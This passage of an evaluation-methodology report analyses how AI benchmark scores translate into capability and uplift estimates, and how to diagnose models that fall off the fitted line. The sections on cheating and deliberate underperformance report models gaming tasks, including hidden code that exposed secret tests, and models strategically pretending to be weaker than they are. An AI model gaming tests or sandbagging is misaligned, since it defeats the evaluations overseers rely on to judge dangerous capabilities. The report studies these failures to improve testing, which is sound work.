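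The trial may instead have been too small and too early to detect the models' help. With success rates as low as those in the internet-only group, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Many participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Newer models make fewer of the kinds of mistakes that held people back, and novices are getting more practice with AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

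I think the evidence fits modest help with individual steps better than no help or a large effect. It applies to unsupervised novices using 2025 models, and we can infer little from it about experts using 2026 models.

### Why three trials cannot fix a slope

Plotting the trial against VCT scores requires a single score for the models, but participants used many models, and two more became available during the study. OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the text, Gemini 32.6% and Claude 25.7%. The trial's horizontal position could reasonably be anywhere from 38% to 44%, depending on which model's score is used. Its vertical position depends as much on the participants' skill and training as on the model, because the trial measures how well a person does with a model.

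Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their last session. By July, leading models scored about 52% on the VCT, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, which would require several comparable trials, each with a different model.

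Suppose there were three trials like Hong's, using models that score 30%, 40% and 50% on the VCT, and that they found uplift ratios of 1.20, 1.42 and 1.70. On a logarithmic scale these points lie almost exactly on a line, and each extra 10 points on the VCT multiplies the ratio by 1.19. The published interval of 0.74 to 2.62 implies a standard error for the logarithm of each ratio of about

ln(2.62/0.74)/3.92 = 0.32

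The standard error of the slope is then

0.32/√(10² + 0² + 10²) = 0.023 per VCT point

This is 0.23 per 10 points, so the 95% interval for the true multiplier is 0.76 to 1.86. For each 10-point increase on the VCT, the change in uplift might be anywhere from a fall of about a quarter to a near doubling. If the trials counted only people who finished all the core tasks, the interval would be 0.48 to 2.93.

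Standard regression software could hide this problem. It estimates the error from how far the points fall from the line, and these three happen to lie almost exactly on it, so the software would report an interval of 1.14 to 1.24. If their distance from the line had been typical for trials this noisy, the interval would run from about 0.07 to 22, because three points give almost no information about the scatter. A prediction interval for a fourth trial would be even wider.

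Adding participants would narrow the realistic interval, but slowly. Each trial would need about 1,000 people just for that interval to exclude a multiplier of 1, which means no relation.

The real data are even more limited. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists three models with written-test scores of about 35%, 38% and 52%. It gives uplift ratios of 1.82 and 1.97 for the first two, but describes the third model's uplift only as "modest". A line through the first two, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, would predict a ratio of about 2.9 for the third.

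The ratio can differ even for the same model. The 1.82 is for Claude Opus 4, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives 2.53 for that model. The two numbers probably come from different tasks, since the 1.82 compares scores for written protocols, and Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as being about acquiring biological weapons.

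Other studies in the same comparison differ just as much in participants, tasks and outcome measures, so plotting the studies together would mostly show differences in design. OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most mild uplift, which wasn't statistically significant. A laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence of uplift. The framework's own trial used 527 teams and also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Overall uplift was below the framework's threshold, and biology was the area of least concern.

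### Designs that need fewer trials

The cheapest improvement is to test several models in one trial. Suppose three groups of 77 people each use a different model and a fourth group of 77 uses only the internet. This takes 308 people, while three separate trials would take 459. All three models share one comparison group, so chance variation in that group's results raises or lowers every ratio equally and doesn't affect the slope. In the invented example, this would narrow the interval for the multiplier to between 0.87 and 1.63.

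Including a much weaker model would help even more. If the models scored 10%, 30% and 50% on the VCT and the slope stayed the same, the interval would be 1.02 to 1.39, which just excludes 1, the value for no relation. This assumes that nearly all the error comes from the limited number of participants. Participants would also have to stick to their assigned model, unlike in either of the 2026 trials above.

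Testers can also use the same sub-tasks in the written test and the trial. For example, choosing the right DNA fragments can be a written question for the model and a step in the trial for the novice. A tester could then see whether people with models gain most on the steps that the models handle best alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. It also warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. Sub-tasks would provide many data points from a single trial. These would show where a model helps, but not how much more a better model would help.

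A more modest option is to use written tests only to rule out danger. A model that can't solve laboratory problems when an expert describes them clearly is unlikely to solve them for a confused novice. This argument doesn't require knowing how much a model's help increases with its score, only that models with very low scores provide little help. A high score doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous, so the developer has to run a more demanding test.

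The cut-off still needs a safety margin because a model's own score may not be an upper limit on what people can do with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using several models outscored the best single model. A knowledgeable model can also look safe because it refuses to answer. The method can still save effort with smaller models, but it is now of little use for the strongest ones, which score well above the virologists' average on the VCT.

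### How developers combine the tests

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or technical report describing its safety tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, combines written tests with a small trial with novices.

Its VCT result covers only 107 of the test's 279 questions, those that don't need images, and Reflection cautions against reading it as a score on the full test. Leaving out the image questions matters for uplift, because 60% of the people with models in Hong's trial uploaded images. Having fewer questions also makes the score less precise. Near 50%, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 3 for the full test.

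The second written test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because of their potential use in weapons. The human comparison score comes from experts who answered only questions in their own fields, so no single expert achieved it on the whole test.

The novice trial compared two models, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection uses the trial as one input to an overall judgement of risk. That seems right, because a null result from a small trial can't cancel out a high written score, and neither test measures physical skill.

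Anthropic explicitly uses some results to rule capabilities out. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic could not rule out its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons based on the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, so it treated the threshold as crossed as a precaution. In 2026, Claude Mythos beat at least 75% of human participants on a biological design test. Anthropic called this a "necessary but not sufficient" early indicator of the capability behind its second, higher threshold. By that logic, a low score would have ruled out the capability, but Anthropic still needed other evidence after the high score.

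## What makes a translation fail, and how to tell the causes apart

Suppose a ninth model joins the eight invented ones. It scores 75% on quiz A but only 12% on agentic test B, where the fitted line predicts about 39%, with a prediction interval of 31% to 48%. Its residual is −1.56 logits, about eleven times the spread of the other eight models' residuals. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because if B had 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 39% would pass 12 or fewer less than once in a million runs.

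What the developer should do depends on the cause. If the model memorised the quiz answers, 12% may be a fair measure of its hacking skill. But if its harness kept deleting its notes, the model may be able to do everything the quiz score implies, and the 12% could make it look much safer than it is.

### One model, one developer or every new model

If other recent models still score inside their prediction intervals, the tester can keep the curve and investigate only the ninth model. About one ordinary model in 20 will fall outside its 95% interval, but not by this much.

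If the company's other models also score far below the line, the cause is probably something the company reuses, such as its training data. Three such models from one company are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because related models tend to have similar residuals. If the gap is consistent, the tester can fit a separate line for that company, which Claude models might need on some pairs of tests.

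If new models from several developers all fall below the line, the curve has shifted. Without a shift, a new model should be about equally likely to land above or below the line, so five unrelated models would all fall below it only about 3% of the time. After a shift, the eight old models are a poor guide to new ones and the 52% trigger is no longer justified, so the tester has to refit the curve to newer models.

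None of these patterns identifies a cause on its own. Contamination, for example, can affect one model that trained on leaked answers, a family of models that share a dataset, or every new model once the questions have spread across the web.

### Contamination

One way to check for contamination is to write new problems similar to those in the original test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,205 such problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, the public set of school mathematics problems. The comparison is only useful if the two sets are about equally hard, so the researchers gave both to people who had not written any of the problems. In 15 minutes, these people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.

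Models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on them, whatever its size, while the strongest models of the time showed almost no gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones.

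Memorisation seems to explain only part of the gap. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The model Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but showed little sign of memorisation. The Llemma models, whose published training data contain a few GSM8k problems, had almost no gap.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) points out that the GSM1k comparison had no statistical test, and that slight differences between the two sets may explain part of the gaps. Its own method measures contamination as the difference between a model's actual score on the suspect benchmark and the score predicted from a reference benchmark. The prediction comes from running 20 models from established developers on both benchmarks and fitting a smooth curve by matching percentile ranks. In the paper's example,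 a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark should score 37% on the suspect one, but scores 72%, a difference of 35 points. Resampling the models and the questions gives a 0.01% chance of a difference this large without contamination.

The method detected 98% of the deliberately contaminated models, and its estimates of score inflation were close to the true values (R² of 0.94). It also found that one Mistral model scored about 8 points too high on GSM8k, which fits the GSM1k result for that family. But it measures inflation relative to the reference models, so it can't detect contamination they all share.

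Every model tested on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults, may be contaminated, in which case none would stand out from the others. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash recalled the line numbers of the change when given only a task's ID.

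To check the ninth model, the tester can give all nine models a fresh copy of quiz A. If contamination is the whole explanation, the others should keep roughly their old scores and the ninth should fall to about 48%, the score at which the line predicts 12% on B. That drop would be far larger than any in the GSM1k study. A drop of 8 points would leave the model at 67%, where the line predicts 28% on B.

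### Training aimed at the cheap test

A developer can raise a quiz score without using any of its questions, such as by training on similar ones or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best. Zhang and colleagues include both among their explanations for score gaps without memorisation. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the top three small models on a public leaderboard were selected by score. These models' GSM8k scores were about 9 points too high compared with fresh questions of the same kind, and more than 10 points too high compared with a different mathematics test. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, so some would reach the top partly because their makers had picked them by score.

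Fresh questions in the same style may not remove this kind of inflation, because the model has learned the style. A quiz written by other people in another format is a better check. The developer can also test versions of the model saved during training. If the quiz score jumps late in training while the score on B stays flat, the last stage of training probably improved the model's performance on the quiz more than it improved the skill.

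Developers have the opposite incentive, to lower the quiz score, once a high score triggers an expensive test or a delayed release. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers may train a model to underperform if they want it to seem less capable of something dangerous. A company could lower the score less openly by removing the quiz's topics from the training data but keeping everything useful for B.

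Suppose this lowers a model's quiz score from 75% to 50%, while it could still score 39% on B. The line now predicts 13%, and the model's quiz score is below the 52% trigger, so B isn't run. The residual would be large and positive, but nobody can calculate it without a score on B. A developer can guard against this by running B on a few randomly chosen models below the trigger.

### Faulty items and ceilings

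Faulty items usually affect every strong model, so they bend the curve instead of pushing one model off it. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all 138 of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as using a function name that the problem description never mentions. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

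About 82 of the benchmark's problems (16%) are faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. This false ceiling may largely explain why the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like slowing progress. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that the task did not provide. A score near or above a false ceiling can therefore be a sign of contamination.

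OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that accept an incomplete fix, so the errors can raise a score as well as lower it. The best models had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

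A tester who suspects faulty items should check the tasks that all the strongest models fail and a sample of those they pass, then remove the faulty ones and rescore every model. Faulty items are unlikely to explain the ninth model's score of 12%, because the models with quiz scores of 70% and 80% scored 35% and 48% on the same test B.

A real ceiling on the quiz leaves strong models bunched near 100% even though their scores on B still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, October 2026) tests whether transcripts, the full records of how models solve tasks, still contain useful information at that point. To recreate the situation with past models, the researchers kept only the items that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved, and only the newer models' successful attempts at them. The scores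 then carried no information about which newer model was stronger.

A language model compared pairs of these transcripts for signs of ability, and the researchers used earlier models to convert its judgements into capability estimates. They checked the estimates against performance on harder items. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the earlier ones. On the capability scale, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5.

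The method worked best for coding and hacking. For mathematics and science, its improvement over the baseline was not statistically significant. The hacking transcripts came from Cybench and InterCode, where models often obtain flags without a real attack, so some attempts counted as successful may have used a shortcut.

The method failed for the first models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in early 2025. It underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the squared error, but that improvement could be due to chance. Transcripts can keep a test useful for longer while new models resemble old ones, but they can fail under the same shifts that make a curve fail.

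### A different harness or weaker elicitation

A harness can lower a score as much as a real lack of skill can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, because the model had solved an open problem in mathematics and beaten commercial video games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff read the transcripts and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game grew too long.

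OpenAI then ran the public games again, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a gain of 1.4 on the logit scale, which is nearly enough to explain the ninth model's residual of −1.56. The comparison is rough because an ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency compared with people, not a simple pass rate.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the benchmark's organisers later found an even larger gap for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. Across different reasoning-effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but were all above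 96% in the second, so a curve fitted to scores from one harness would be useless for the other.

ARC Prize treats the two results as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the second measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other gives a misleading gap between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

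The tester should check the ninth model's logs for lost notes, rejected commands and runs that end early, then rerun the model with a better harness or more elicitation effort. The tester should also rerun some of the original eight models in the same way. If only the ninth model improves, the old setup suited it badly. If they all improve by a similar amount, the ninth is still an outlier, and the tester needs a new curve for the new harness.

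### Cheating on the task

Models sometimes pass a task by breaking its rules. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model's intermediate answers contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

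How METR scored these attempts changed the result more than twentyfold. The last column of the table shows the same choice for an invented version of the ninth model, which passes 12 of B's 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 27:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval | Ninth model's score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 12% |
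| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 16% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | 39% |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In effect, METR relied on an informal translation from other tests. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

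The ninth model would fall exactly on the line if its cheating counted as success. But counting the cheating as either success or failure doesn't show whether the model could have solved the 27 tasks honestly. To find out, the tester has to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. The wording of the instructions matters too, since METR believes prompts and task descriptions can affect how often a model cheats.

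### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose. This matters most for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. If a safety case relies on the model's inability to do something dangerous, a low score supports it only if the model was trying to succeed. Balesni and colleagues cite experiments in which models strategically pretended to be less capable than they were.

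One proposal is to test models at regular steps of general capability, for example as the computing power used in training increases. If larger models usually score higher on a dangerous-capability test, a larger model that scores the same or lower deserves investigation. This method works only if scores rise smoothly, because the tester needs to know what score to expect before a low one is suspicious. The models must also differ only in size and computing power. That is hard to arrange for models from different companies, and a new training method can break the trend even within one company.

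The tester also needs to know how far honest models' scores scatter around the forecast. For the eight invented models, a forecast of 39% has a lower bound of 31%, so a model that held back slightly and scored 33% would look normal. The scatter can be much wider for real models. On the line fitted to the Qwen models' hacking scores, a model forecast to score 60% could score 15% without standing out.

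A model that deliberately underperforms on both tests may leave no residual. Suppose it could score 75% on A and 39% on B but instead scores 50% and 13%. Its point still lies on the line, and it stays below the trigger. Only evidence from outside the two tests, such as the model's size or its results in other subjects, could reveal the underperformance.

If the tester suspects that the ninth model is holding back on B, they could check by training it briefly on examples of good performance on very similar tasks. Balesni and colleagues argue that a model that does well on those examples would find it hard to fail at new tasks of the same kind. They are less sure about long agentic tasks, where the model's own actions can lead to situations unlike the examples. A large gain doesn't prove the model held back on purpose, because it may have needed the practice. Giving the same training to a comparable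 model would show how much practice alone helps.

### Tests that measure different abilities

Sometimes both scores are right. The ninth model may know a lot about security and still lose track of a long attack, as two open-weight models seemed to do on AISI's simulated network. The tester can check this by giving the model each step of B as a separate task. If it passes most steps alone but can't complete the sequence, it probably lacks persistence or planning rather than knowledge. Its score on another security quiz should then be consistent with its score on A, and its score on another long hacking task with its score on B.

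A difference in answer format can have the same effect. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8k with MathQA, another mathematics test, the small model Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8k than expected. They suspect the format, because GSM8k lets a model write out its working, while MathQA is multiple choice and, as they ran it, required an immediate answer. Phi-2's training had focused on reasoning, which it could write out only on GSM8k. When they replaced MathQA with new questions in GSM8k's style, they found no significant inflation.

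### The causes side by side

These patterns overlap, so a tester will often need more than one check. The tester can start by reading the existing transcripts from B, which requires no new run and can reveal lost notes, rejected commands or cheating.

| Cause | Pattern | Run that would confirm it | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Score too high on a test with public questions | Fresh copy of the test, for all models | Phi and Mistral models on GSM8k |
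| Training aimed at the cheap test | Quiz score changes late in training, B stays flat | Quiz in another style; unfinished versions of the model | Top small models on a public leaderboard |
| Faulty items or a ceiling | All strong models level off together | Item audit, then rescoring; harder items | SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro |
| Different harness or weak elicitation | Low score beside strong results elsewhere; lost notes or early stops | Same tasks in a better harness, with some older models | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
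| Cheating on the task | Score depends heavily on how rule-breaking counts | Same tasks with the loopholes closed | METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Deliberate underperformance | Drop or plateau where a gain was due; possibly no residual | Brief training on good examples, with a comparison model | Experiments only |
| Different abilities | Gap survives fresh items and a better harness | Single steps of B; more tests of each kind | Phi-2 on GSM8k and MathQA |

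### Which of the two tests is wrong

The ninth model would lie on the line if its score on A were 27 points lower, at 48%, or its score on B were 27 points higher, at 39%. The residual is the same whether the A score is too high, the B score is too low, or each is partly wrong.

A third test can help tell the causes apart. The tester runs it on all nine models, fits its relation to A and to B using the first eight, and checks which of the ninth model's scores it predicts better. The choice of test matters because tests with the same format tend to agree. A second quiz would probably give a similar result to the first, even if both overestimate the model's ability to attack a network. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to assume that the model could score at least 39% on B.

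A third test can greatly change the conclusion, as it did for Phi-2. With MathQA as the reference, Phi-2's GSM8k score looked 36 points too high. But Phi-2 scored only 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and both of those tests let it write out its working, unlike MathQA. Most of the 36-point gap therefore came from MathQA.
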